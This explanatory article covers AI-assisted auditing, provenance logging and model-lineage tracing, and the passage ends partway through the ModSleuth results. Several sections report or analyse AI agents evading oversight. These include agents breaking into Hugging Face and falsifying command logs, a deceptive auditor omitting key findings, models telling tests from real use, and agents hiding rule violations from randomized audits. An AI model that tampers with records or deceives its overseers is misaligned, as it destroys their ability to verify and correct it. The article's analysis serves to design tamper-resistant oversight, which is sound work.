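# Using AI to audit and explain other AI systems and trace where they and their outputs came from

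## What AI-assisted auditing is and why it is proposed

AI-assisted auditing is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to examine other AI systems and their outputs. An AI auditor might read the public documents about a model and work out which older models were used to build it. It might also hold hundreds of conversations with a model to look for a hidden flaw, describe what happens inside a model while it answers, or read through an agent's logs after something has gone wrong. People first did this work by hand and still do much of it, but they have begun to give it to AI systems, mostly because there is too much for people to read.

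### Models, agents and the records they leave

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It consists of a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. People don't set the weights by hand. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a very large number of examples, called the training data, and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. An engineer who opens the finished model's file finds the weights but no record of which documents or other models shaped them.

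The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science prepared with help from more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge but does not specialise it for a particular task. Post-training then refines it through methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers increasingly use synthetic data in post-training, meaning data generated by software, often another model. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

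One model can shape another in two ways. A developer can start from the older model's weights, which is easy when anyone can download them, or train a new model on text that the older one wrote, labelled or graded.

An agent is a model that pursues a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to run code on. Its run leaves a transcript of the messages, the actions, the tools' outputs and sometimes the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. AI auditors can be agents too. An auditing agent plans its own steps and uses tools, for example to chat with the model it is testing. A judge model is a simpler auditor that reads a text or transcript and returns a verdict or label.

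### Provenance, audit and explanation

Suppose a company's chatbot keeps recommending one brand of medicine. One investigator could look for the source of this habit, such as a fine-tuning dataset full of advertising copy or an older model that does the same thing. Another could test how often the chatbot names the brand and whether it does so when the patient has an allergy. A third could study what inside the network causes the chatbot to name the brand.

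Provenance is the history of a model, dataset or output, including its sources and every change made to it. Model lineage is the part of that history that concerns earlier models. A dependency graph shows lineage as a network, with models and datasets as nodes and a link wherever one shaped another. An audit is a systematic check of a system against a stated claim, expectation or standard. An explanation is an account of why the system behaves as it does. Provenance, audits and explanations can inform one another, but none can replace the others. For example, a model descended from a flawed parent may have lost the flaw in later training, so only testing its behaviour can show whether the flaw remains.

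Many people use "audit" for something larger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a long-term vision in which outside experts assess the leading AI companies as whole organisations, including their safety and security practices. Its eight design principles include independence from the company, enough access to support the conclusions, a stated level of confidence for each conclusion, a traceable method, and monitoring after the first assessment. An AI auditor could do some of the reading and testing in such a process, but one built by the company under audit would fit less well with the principle of independence.

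### Six kinds of supply-chain information

The question "Where does this model come from?" has several parts. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, separates six kinds of information about a model's supply chain.

| Kind of information | What it covers | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
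| Organisational attribution | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | Which company is accountable, and under which country's law? |
| Weight provenance | The chain of base models, fine-tunes, distillations, merges and other changes behind the weights | Is this a modified copy of an earlier model? |
| Data provenance | The sources of the training and evaluation data, and what developers did to them | Which texts did the model learn from? |
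| Influence through other models' outputs | Models that produced synthetic data, labels, critiques, reasoning or reward signals | Which models wrote or graded the training material? |
| Operational control | Who hosts the running system, updates it or keeps technical authority over it | Who can switch it off or see what users type? |
| Behaviour | Similarities that an observer can measure from outside | Does it respond like some other model? |

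The running example is Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. Knowing the publisher is enough to fill in the first row of the table, but little else. Some Nemotron models began as Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, some began as Meta's Llama models, and others have weights that NVIDIA trained itself. NVIDIA also reports using Qwen models to produce synthetic data, so even a Nemotron model with no Qwen weights may have been trained on Qwen-generated text.

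Which row matters depends on the concern. A ministry worried that a foreign company could read its staff's prompts needs to know about operational control, and a Chinese open-weight model running on the ministry's own computers may give its publisher no access. If the concern is a vulnerability inherited from an earlier model, the final publisher's nationality is almost useless. The ministry would need the history of the weights and data, plus direct tests of the model. Chang and colleagues warn against inferring one kind of information from another, and they apply this warning to their own method, which compares fingerprints, measurable patterns in a model's weights or outputs. Two models may resemble each other because one descends from the other, or because both learned from the same data or the same teacher. Similarity is a reason to investigate and can support other evidence, but it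 does not prove descent.

Their vocabulary is narrower than the one above. They use the unqualified term "model provenance" only for the derivation of weights, which they say includes formal distillation but not training on synthetic data alone. That distinction is hard to maintain, because Bengio and colleagues define distillation as training on a teacher's outputs. Model lineage in the broad sense includes both. None of the six rows covers explanation, so someone could have a complete supply-chain record and still not know why a model does what it does.

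### Who proposes what

Calls for better provenance tools are common, but most are not calls for AI to do the investigating. In their 2026 report, which makes no policy recommendations, Bengio and colleagues review ways to give a model an identifying behaviour or a pattern in its weights, ways to infer whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another, and watermarks and metadata that mark content as AI-generated. With a watermark, someone plants a signal in advance and a detector later looks for it; no AI system reads documents and draws conclusions. The report notes that modifying a model can defeat some identification techniques, and that a thorough map of open-weight models would take large-scale projects that nobody has yet carried out. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had already noted that fairly simple processing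 can remove or forge the signals that mark AI-generated content, and that developers apply such tools inconsistently.

Elsewhere, the 2026 report discusses research on AI tools that help people evaluate answers to complex tasks, and describes these methods as having limited reliability for now. Chang and colleagues advocate provenance tools in general. They want companies to disclose more, with technical checks to back up the disclosures, and their fingerprints are numerical comparisons between models.

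Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) is a clear case of the other kind of proposal. Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a reader who meets a claim in a news article or a chatbot's answer and can open up its whole ancestry. Automated systems would do the work:

1. They break a document into single claims, and tag each one as new or borrowed and as a matter of fact or opinion.
2. They follow the citations behind each claim, then the citations behind those, and estimate links that the author left implicit.
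3. They score the reliability of every source in the chain, looking out for circular citation and conflicts of interest.
4. They store the results in public databases, where people can endorse or dispute a particular link.

This traces claims but doesn't establish which models another model descends from. The two tasks overlap when a claim came from a language model. Forethought concedes that tracing such a claim further back may depend on how the system works and whether its operator cooperates. Tracing is easy when the system looked up documents before answering. When tracing is impossible, the answer could count as a weak source, which would give companies a reason to build systems that show their sources.

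Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, though it expects cost and errors to be problems. For a related tool that would flag misleading rhetoric as people read, it estimated that an hour's reading might use 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and cost at least one dollar, possibly hundreds, at December 2025 prices. Checking everything for everyone would therefore be too expensive, but the cost is trivial for a document that thousands will read.

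*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduced ModSleuth, an agent-based system that reconstructs dependency graphs from public documents. It is the nearest existing counterpart for tracing the lineage of models.

### The argument for letting AI do the reading

Behind these proposals lies an argument that fits in four lines:

1. The record of how AI systems came about and what they do is too large and too scattered for people to read.
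2. AI systems can read it and report what is in it.
3. Checking a finding costs much less than producing it.
4. Therefore AI should do the reading and people should do the checking.

Premise 1 has good support. Adhikesaven and colleagues first tried to draw up dependency graphs by hand as a benchmark for ModSleuth. After many hours on a single model, in a field they know well, they still had nothing reasonably exhaustive. Agents can produce even more text to review. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they had six days on site to examine over a thousand transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI gave them unusually high rate limits so that they could analyse it all quickly. However,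 an AI that reads faster still cannot recover what nobody wrote down. ModSleuth finds only the dependencies that developers have declared somewhere, so its graphs are a lower bound on the true ones.

On premise 2, Adhikesaven and colleagues report that the main difficulties are now deciding what counts as a dependency and working out which of several similarly named models a document refers to, rather than extracting information from documents. Both difficulties are partly questions of definition, which the researchers had to settle before an AI system could apply the answers thousands of times.

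Premise 3 depends on evidence anchors, which many AI auditors use to link each finding to the exact passage or record that supports it. Finding the one sentence in a model's documentation that names an upstream model may take a day, while confirming it takes perhaps a minute. The premise seems right for a single finding, but checking every finding can still take too long. ModSleuth's full graph holds 36,187 anchors, and at a minute each a person would need about 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, to check them. Adhikesaven and colleagues faced this problem with their own results and used a second AI system, a Claude model, to help verify the links. One of the best examples of the method therefore did not keep to the division in line 4, in which machines read and people check.

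### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

The kinds of mistakes an auditor makes determine how much checking a person has to do and what that checking can catch. For example, an AI auditor might read 100 transcripts, 20 in which an agent broke a rule and 80 that are harmless, and flag 24 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |

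The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real cases that the auditor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 67%.

Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. If the same auditor, with the same detection and false-positive rates, reads 1,000 transcripts of which only 20 contain a violation, it catches 16 of the violations but also flags 98 of the 980 harmless transcripts, and its precision drops to 14%. An auditor with acceptable precision on a test set full of violations can therefore produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare.

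The table also shows a gap in premise 3. Finding what an auditor missed takes much more work than checking what it reported. A person who checks the 24 flags will discover the 8 wrong ones. But the 4 violations the auditor missed are among the 76 transcripts it passed, with no anchor pointing to them. The only way to be sure of finding them is to read all 76, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

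### Which premise each objection attacks

The most obvious objection is to premise 2: AI auditors are unreliable. Language models misread documents and state falsehoods with confidence. Forethought points out that errors accumulate when a system repeatedly applies a language model to its own earlier results. Some chains in ModSleuth's graphs have eight links. If a system got each link right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get an eight-link chain entirely right only 66% of the time. Measuring auditors' accuracy can answer this objection, but each task has to be measured separately because an auditor that is hopeless at one may be good enough for another.

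Shared blind spots threaten premise 3, because a check is useful only to the extent that it catches what the auditor missed. If an auditor and a checker each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 10% get past both and the check adds nothing. Two systems have correlated errors when they fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Models that learned from similar data or from each other's outputs can be expected to have such errors. ModSleuth ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its verifier also came from Anthropic's model family. Human checkers should be more independent, but Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system more than it deserves. A tired reviewer may therefore approve well-formatted findings without catching the auditor's errors.

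The last main objection is that the auditor might deceive. This weakens premise 2, which assumes that a system able to read the record will also report what it finds there, and further weakens premise 3. A deceptive auditor could choose what to hide, whereas honest mistakes are more or less random. It could supply an accurate anchor for every finding it reported and leave out the one that mattered, and every check of its report would succeed. Testing the auditor beforehand gives limited protection. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, and an auditor that could do so might perform faultlessly on the trial cases and still deceive in real use.

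Premise 1 still holds despite all of this. Someone who rejects AI auditors still has to read the thousand transcripts some other way, read a sample, or leave most of them unread.

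## Recording how models and outputs are produced

The easiest time to find out how a model is made is during its development, when software can log the data files, settings and program versions in under a second. Investigators who arrive later have to guess or rely on published documents, which are often incomplete. Ordinary logging software can keep most of this record without AI. People usually use language models afterwards to summarise the log, explain it or answer questions about it, and the models' output can differ from the log.

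### A common form for provenance records

*PROV-DM* (2013) is a widely used standard for such records, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a model or a printed book. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. People and companies count as agents, so the term is broader here than in "AI agent".

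Take the chatbot that keeps recommending one brand of medicine. A small record of its training and of one answer, in PROV's notation, might look like this:

```
entity(pharmacy_texts)
entity(chatbot)
entity(question)
entity(answer)
activity(training_run)
activity(reply)
agent(company)

used(training_run, pharmacy_texts)
wasGeneratedBy(chatbot, training_run)
wasAssociatedWith(training_run, company)
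used(reply, chatbot)
used(reply, question)
wasGeneratedBy(answer, reply)
```

An investigator can start from the last line of the record and work backwards. The answer came from a reply that used the chatbot, the chatbot came from a training run that used the pharmacy texts, and the company was responsible for the training run. If the texts are full of advertising copy, that may help explain the answer.

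It is only a lead, because the record doesn't show that the texts caused the recommendation. W3C treats derivation as a separate relation that someone has to assert. In its example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but few people would say that the painting derives from that paint. Derivation requires an activity that used one thing and produced the other, but that isn't sufficient, and the standard doesn't specify how to establish the rest. If the company had trained the chatbot on ten datasets, the log would contain ten "used" lines and wouldn't show which dataset the habit came from.

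The standard also lets users record the provenance of a provenance record. A set of statements like the one above can form a bundle, which is itself an entity, so users can also record who wrote it and when. A reader could then see, for example, that the company under suspicion had written the entire record.

A complete log of how a very simple model was produced nearly explains the model. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) logged a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Their log held the training and test data, the cleaning steps and the resulting line. They then followed the log by hand in Microsoft Excel, removing the empty data points, standardising the input variable and fitting the line, and got the same function as the original program. For models too complex to simulate by hand,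 they pair the log with counterfactual explanations, which show what change to an input would have changed the output. A large language model is too complex to replay in a spreadsheet, so even a complete log can leave its behaviour unexplained.

### A signed bill of materials for a training run

Most public documentation of models consists of model cards, which briefly describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically fill in such templates by hand after development ends. Outsiders have no way to tell whether developers filled in a card completely or even honestly.

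Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, hand the job to the platform on which the training happens. Their system, from Ghent University and the research institute imec, produces an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of everything that went into a model. It works as follows:

1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings. The engineer can't run any other code on the platform.
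2. A worker machine trains the model inside an isolated container and records the settings, the software environment, the use of computing resources and the results.
3. The worker computes a hash of every file, including the dataset and the finished model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code.
4. It writes the hashes into a statement of what happened and signs the statement with the platform's private key. Then it generates the bill of materials and signs that too.
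5. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from the platform. They can also recompute the hash of a model they have received and compare it with the one in the record.

Deterministic software does all of this, and no language model writes any part of the record. In test runs of 5 to 100 passes through the data, training took 13 to 231 seconds, while producing the bill of materials took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, regardless of the run's length.

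The evidence on security is weaker. Vandendriessche and colleagues state that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all the files, but they support this with an analysis of possible attacks and don't report how many changes they tried or how many were caught. The claim is plausible in a narrow sense, because comparing hashes is a well-understood way to detect changed files. But hashing doesn't prevent attacks that happen before or around it. A poisoned dataset in a valid format still gets a valid signature. An intruder who breaks out of the container can corrupt the training itself, and one who steals the private key can sign a false record.

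The platform also runs only pre-approved jobs in the TensorFlow framework, for classification and regression on tables and images, and its makers call it a proof of concept. A company that trains large language models with its own code could not use it as it stands. Special hardware that isolates a program and provides evidence of what it ran might one day loosen these restrictions.

The record identifies the exact file that the engineer uploaded as a starting model, but not where that file came from. Linking several bills of materials to trace a model's full lineage is still future work.

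### Recording what agents do

In the small record above, AIBoMGen would cover the lines up to the chatbot but not the answer. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) covers how the answer is produced. The researchers, mostly at Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories in the United States, extended PROV to record each call to a language model as a separate activity, with the prompt and the response as entities, and to treat an AI agent as one kind of PROV agent.

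To use the system, a programmer adds a line above the code of each tool the agent can use and routes the agent's calls to the language model through a small wrapper. Whenever a tool runs, the software records its inputs and outputs. The wrapper saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. A central service combines these entries with records from the rest of the process in one graph, which links the agent's decisions to the data that came before them and the results that came after.

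Their example is a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics simulation predicts how different control settings would affect the next one, and a scoring program rates the options. An agent then asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose. Each choice affects the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad decision may spoil all the layers that follow. With the graph, a user who finds a faulty decision can trace it back through the response, the prompt and the scores to the sensor readings, and forward to every later layer that depended on it.

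The capture is deterministic. Language models appear only as the systems being recorded and in a chat window where users can query the database in plain English. Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system with five example queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live link between sensors and simulation was still under development. They report no measurements of how often queries returned the right records or how much the logging slowed the work. The format has room for the version of the model and its tools, but this first implementation records only the agent's identifier and name, so the log might not show an update to the agent partway through a month of printing.

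One of the five queries is meant to return the reasoning behind a decision, and it retrieves what the language model wrote in its response. The log is good evidence that the model produced those words, but even better logging can't show whether they describe how the model arrived at its choice.

A companion study, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025), covers the chat interface, where a language model translates the user's question into a database query. The model is given the structure of the database but not the raw records. The study tested LLaMA, GPT, Gemini and Claude models on questions about what happened, when, who was involved and how. If a model mistranslates a question, the query can return genuine records that answer a different one.

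### Turning the log into a summary

*Workflow Cards* (2026) condenses the log of one run into a document of a few pages that a person or a language model can read directly. The template starts with a plain description of the run, followed by its identity, times and status, then the hardware and software. It then gives totals for the whole run and a free-text field for observations, followed by an entry for each stage and a list of the important input and output files. A tilde marks a value that the logger did not capture, which is sensible because a blank field might look like a zero or an oversight.

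Mechanical rules produce most of the card. The generator groups log entries by stage, calculates durations from start and end times, counts successes and failures, and totals the computing resources used. In the study, the language models mainly answered questions using the card.

In the more realistic of two tests, the researchers logged a four-step climate-forecasting workflow and asked two models, nemotron-nano-3 and gpt-oss-120b, 17 questions about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers averaged about 0.45 when they had to query the database through its structure and about 0.87 when they had the card. The same two models graded the answers, with one human expert as a check. The expert's ratings correlated with the models' average at 0.74 and differed from it by 0.13 on average.

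Some of that gap probably comes from the grading, because the model judges were considerably harsher than the human on the answers from database queries. The direction of the result is still convincing and unsurprising, since a model given the facts does better than one that has to find them. But a high score only means that an answer matches the reference answer. If a card contained a false statement, a model that repeated it accurately could score well but would not be useful.

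The example card in the same paper shows how that could happen. It describes a model file as the fine-tuned version of a deep-learning model of the Earth system, but gives its size as 1,965 bytes, enough for fewer than 500 weights at the usual four bytes each. It describes a 1,500-byte output file as a complete seven-day forecast in 28 steps, or about 54 bytes a step, although the single starting state takes up more than 8 million bytes. The observations field explains that the output is small because it holds only the predicted fields, which sounds reasonable but can hardly be right. Perhaps the run used a tiny stand-in for the real model, or the logger measured the wrong files. Either way, the fluent descriptions don't match the logged numbers, and a reader who skipped the numbers would miss the mismatch. The researchers don't say whether a person or a language model wrote the descriptions.

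### Cards that a language model writes

The other test certainly used text written by a language model. No public workflow cards existed, so the researchers took five real fine-tuning projects from Hugging Face and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent the details of each run, constrained by the projects' real model cards and data cards. GPT-4o then answered 33 questions using various combinations of the documents. It scored 0.611 with all of them, 0.619 with the workflow card alone, and 0.265 with everything except the workflow card.

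Those numbers support the template, which seems to have places for information that other cards leave out. They can't show that AI writes accurate documentation, because there was no real run to check the generated fields against, so nobody could count how many were false. The researchers say they did not test factual correctness. Even on questions about the workflow itself, GPT-4o scored only 0.40 with the complete set of documents.

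Measuring the error rate of AI-written cards would take a different experiment. Someone would log real training runs, have a model write a card from each log, and count both the statements that the log doesn't support and the important log entries that the card leaves out. Omissions are harder to find, as they are for any auditor. Until somebody runs this experiment for a particular model and type of log, an AI-written card is best treated as a draft. Software can copy fields such as dates, file names and hashes straight from the log without a language model.

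A card can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because someone decided beforehand what to log. Kalokyri and colleagues built a tool that automatically records how medical-imaging models are made, using PROV and similar standards. They argue that it should keep details of only the final selected model, because recording every training run would add a lot of overhead. That is understandable, but a reader of the record could not tell how many versions the developers had trained before choosing the one that did best on the test, which affects how far the test result can be trusted.

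### Explaining a result in conversation

Unlike summaries, explanations often need to differ from reader to reader. A doctor and a programmer who ask why a system gave an answer may want different parts of its history. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that builds the explanation together with the user. The agent would pick the relevant parts of a detailed provenance record, adjust the level of detail during the conversation, and perhaps point to parts of a diagram while describing how the data moved through the system.

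Their prototype, a chatbot, is much simpler. It explains the results of a program that learns to describe a category from examples. For the category of Oscar-winning actors, the examples include Leonardo DiCaprio and Meryl Streep, and the counterexamples include Keanu Reeves and Harrison Ford. Deterministic software adds the data sources, the method used to extract the information, and the chat so far to the prompt. A language model writes everything the user reads, and it can mix this provenance with its own general knowledge.

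The test used a language model in place of human users. The model played six characters, including a curious citizen, a business strategist and a data skeptic, who asked about ten categories in three-turn conversations. A judge model then rated the conversations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Average scores for correctness and fidelity ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 depending on the character. Scores were lower for engagement (3.2 to 4.0) and transparency (3.4 to 4.0).

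The published sample conversation gives some reason to doubt the highest scores. The data skeptic asks how the category applies to an actor who won an Oscar for something other than acting. The chatbot replies that, based on the metadata, the category is specifically about Oscars for acting, then adds that the metadata has no information on the other case. The second statement undercuts the first, which is a guess from a couple of examples. Yet the data skeptic's conversations averaged 5.0 for correctness and fidelity, with no variation, so the judge seems to have found nothing wrong with this one. The sample replies also lack evidence anchors, so a user can't see which sentences come from the provenance record and which from the model's general knowledge.

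Kalo and colleagues are unsure whether simulated users are a good substitute for people, and they suggest checking their scores against how well the explanations help with a real task. That would be a much better test. Researchers could plant a known fault in a workflow, let some people question the chatbot and others read the raw log, and count how many in each group find the fault.

### When the recorded system can alter the record

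The errors described so far were unintentional, but a capable agent may also have a motive to tamper with its log, especially if it expects someone to check it. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents developed ways to make a command log show actions different from the ones they had taken.

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans and Holden (2026) analyse this problem using the economics of law enforcement. In the standard theory, people break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Inspections can then be rare as long as penalties are large. Fines for people are limited by their wealth, but the developer of an AI agent can set far larger penalties because the developer writes the objective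 that the agent trains on, including the size of the penalties.

Concealment changes the calculation. In a simplified example with numbers that aren't from the paper, the penalty for a violation is 100 points, and an agent can use 6 points of effort to hide the evidence, after which an audit finds it only one time in five.

| Share of runs audited | Expected cost of an open violation | Expected cost of a hidden violation | Share of violations caught |
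|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 5% (violations are open) |
| 20% | 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 4% (violations are hidden) |

At the lower audit rate, hiding isn't worth the effort, and agents that would gain more than 5 points break the rule openly. At the higher rate, agents that would gain between 5 and 10 points stop breaking it, while those that would gain more continue but hide their violations. Quadrupling the number of audits therefore prevents some violations, but the audits catch a smaller share of those that remain. An overseer who saw only the audit reports might overestimate the improvement from the drop in detected cases.

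Gans and Holden conclude more generally that under stronger auditing, the violations that still occur are better hidden. They also find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if some evidence survives the attempt to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs the overseer will audit. In the illustration, with a penalty of 10,000 points and a 5% audit rate, an agent would lose 106 points on average even for a hidden violation. But if hiding destroyed all the evidence, the agent would never lose more than the 6 points of effort needed to hide the violation, however large the penalty and however frequent the audits.

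When evidence can disappear completely, the remaining options are to make violations less rewarding, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping, or to make concealment harder. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that all this is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. The prediction applies to agents that understand how their overseers audit and score them and that weigh the expected gains and penalties. An agent that breaks a rule because it misread its instructions would not respond to the audit rate.

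Measured against these conditions, AIBoMGen's design is sound for its narrow task, because only the platform can write to the storage that holds its records. PROV-AGENT is more exposed to tampering because it starts its record inside the tools' code, and its evaluation did not include an agent that tried to interfere. An agent with permission to edit that code, as a coding agent might have, could switch off the logging or falsify an entry before it left the machine. Sending each entry immediately to a computer the agent can't reach would protect entries already sent, but it wouldn't correct any that were false when they were sent.

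## Reconstructing a model's lineage from public documents

Few published models come with a signed training log, and the weights don't link back to the training data, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Tracing the Data Trail*. Anyone reconstructing a model's lineage therefore has to rely on what its developers chose to publish: papers, model cards, dataset cards, training scripts and configuration files. Each of these usually covers one step of a long process. ModSleuth, an agent-based system built by Adhikesaven and colleagues, reads this material and joins the steps into a dependency graph.

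Adhikesaven and colleagues tried reconstructing the lineage of four model releases with unusually good documentation. Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, is open down to its training data. Nemotron 3 Super is a large model from NVIDIA, DR Tulu is a model for writing research reports, and SmolLM3 is a small model from Hugging Face.

### What counts as a dependency

A model clearly depends on its training dataset, but it is less clear how to classify another model that graded the examples in that dataset, or a rival's paper that inspired a design choice. Adhikesaven and colleagues call a dependency direct if it shapes the model's weights or training data, and indirect if it influences development without entering the training. They divide both kinds by the role the upstream model or dataset played. The last column counts the links that lead back from at least one of the four releases.

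| Role | Kind | Example | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training input | Direct | Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on the FineMath dataset | 813 |
| Operation on training data | Direct | A Qwen model wrote maths problems for Nemotron's training data | 350 |
| Descent through weights | Direct | NVIDIA built a reward model, which scores answers during training, on top of a Qwen model | 28 |
| Evaluation | Indirect | Ai2 tested Olmo 3 on the IFEval benchmark | 360 |
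| Methodology | Indirect | SmolLM3 uses a training technique similar to one in Llama 3 | 103 |

Only 28 links, fewer than 2%, involve one model starting from another's weights. Models shape later models far more often by writing, filtering or rewriting their training data, so an investigator who traced only weights would miss nearly all of the links.

Careful developers "decontaminate" their training data by removing questions that also appear in the benchmarks they will use for testing. ModSleuth's definitions count each of those benchmarks as a direct dependency, because it determined which examples stayed in. Two small models in the MegaMath family each have eleven such dependencies because their developers cleaned the data against eleven benchmarks. Using the number of direct dependencies as a measure of risk would therefore penalize developers for decontaminating their data.

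### How ModSleuth builds the graph

ModSleuth splits the work into phases:

1. It gathers the papers, cards, code and configuration files for a release.
2. Short-lived AI workers read these sources, pick out the models and datasets, and work out which ones the various names refer to.
3. Further workers propose links between them, each with a role, a description and evidence anchors. The system then reconciles these proposals and checks them against fixed rules.
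4. It repeats the process for the upstream models and datasets it has just found, until the documentation runs out.

Resolving model names is hard because they can be ambiguous. "Llama 3" can mean a family of models, a model of one particular size, or the version of that model that Meta trained to follow instructions. ModSleuth uses an "identity lattice", which orders names from general to specific. If a paper mentions only "Llama 3", ModSleuth can link to the family instead of guessing which member the writer meant. It can make the link more specific if it later finds the exact model name in a training script.

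Reading code as well as prose matters because about 24% of the links in the full graph are supported only by training code, and 67% are supported by only one type of source. Someone who read only the Hugging Face cards would have found at most 40% of the links.

### From Llama to SmolLM3, link by link

One of the chains that ModSleuth recovered starts at Meta's Llama and ends at SmolLM3. Working backwards from SmolLM3, the documents are these:

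1. **SmolLM3 to FineMath.** SmolLM3's model card lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, among the pre-training data. It doesn't name Llama as an upstream source.
2. **FineMath to a classifier.** According to the dataset card for Hugging Face's *FineMath*, the company took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used a classifier to keep the most educational ones. Pages needed a score of at least 3 on a 5-point scale, and the ones that passed make up 34 billion tokens.
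3. **The classifier to its training labels.** The card for Hugging Face's *FineMath classifier* reports that the company trained it on one million annotations of web pages.
4. **The labels to Llama.** The same card names the annotator as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

Llama scored a sample of pages, a small classifier was trained to imitate the scores, and the classifier's scores determined which pages SmolLM3 learned mathematics from. As far as this chain goes, SmolLM3 contains none of Llama's weights and was not trained on any text that Llama wrote. Llama's influence is real but diluted, and it cannot be discovered from SmolLM3's own model card.

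The two Hugging Face cards give different starting points for the chain. The classifier's card links to Llama 3, but the dataset's card names Llama 3.1, a later model. One card may contain a mistake, or they may describe different classifiers, since the dataset card mentions training a new one during a later round of filtering. Hugging Face also left a template comment in the source file of the classifier's card, advising the owner to proofread and complete the card. A checker who opened only the classifier's card would confirm the link to Llama 3 within a minute and have no reason to suspect a problem. An evidence anchor proves that somebody published a statement, but the statement can still be wrong.

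SmolLM3 has a similar connection through its programming data. Its configuration files list parts of Stack-Edu, a collection of code. The card for Hugging Face's *stack-edu-classifier-cpp*, one of the filters used to build that collection, identifies Llama 3.1 as the annotator.

### What the chain implies about licences

The version of Llama matters because Meta changed the terms. The Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3.1 licence allows it, but developers who distribute a model they trained or improved with those outputs must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

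Whether Hugging Face broke either rule is unclear. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of a small text-encoding model, which few people would call a large language model, so training it on Llama 3's scores probably didn't violate the earlier licence. It is harder to say whether a developer "uses" Llama's outputs to improve SmolLM3 when the outputs only trained a filter. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave this open, which seems right. Under the later licence, the classifier itself is the more obvious concern, because Hugging Face trained it directly on Llama's outputs and its name doesn't begin with "Llama". A private agreement with Meta would settle the matter either way, but it wouldn't appear in the public documents. A lawyer can therefore use the chain only to identify which licences to read and which step to ask about.

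Some developers act as though the risk is real. Ai2 replaced Llama models with Qwen models in certain recipes for making mathematics and code data. It also filtered an NVIDIA dataset so that Olmo 3 would learn only from reasoning examples produced without Llama models.

The licence label on a final product is a poor substitute for tracing licences back to their sources. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit that legal experts helped to design, compared the labels on Hugging Face with the licences that datasets' original authors had chosen. In 66% of cases the label belonged to a different category of permitted use, often a more permissive one. Restrictions also tend to be lost between datasets and applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed licences from datasets through models to applications and found that permissive ones were preserved 95.1% of the time, while every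 category that imposes obligations was preserved less than 7% of the time. Even a correct label may lack the required documents. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found both the full licence text and the required notices in 74.2% of applications on GitHub, but in only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models on Hugging Face.

### How much it finds

Adhikesaven and colleagues compared ModSleuth with four general-purpose AI systems. Each of the four got a single long prompt with the same definitions and an instruction to trace dependencies upstream. The score is the number of links a verifier confirmed.

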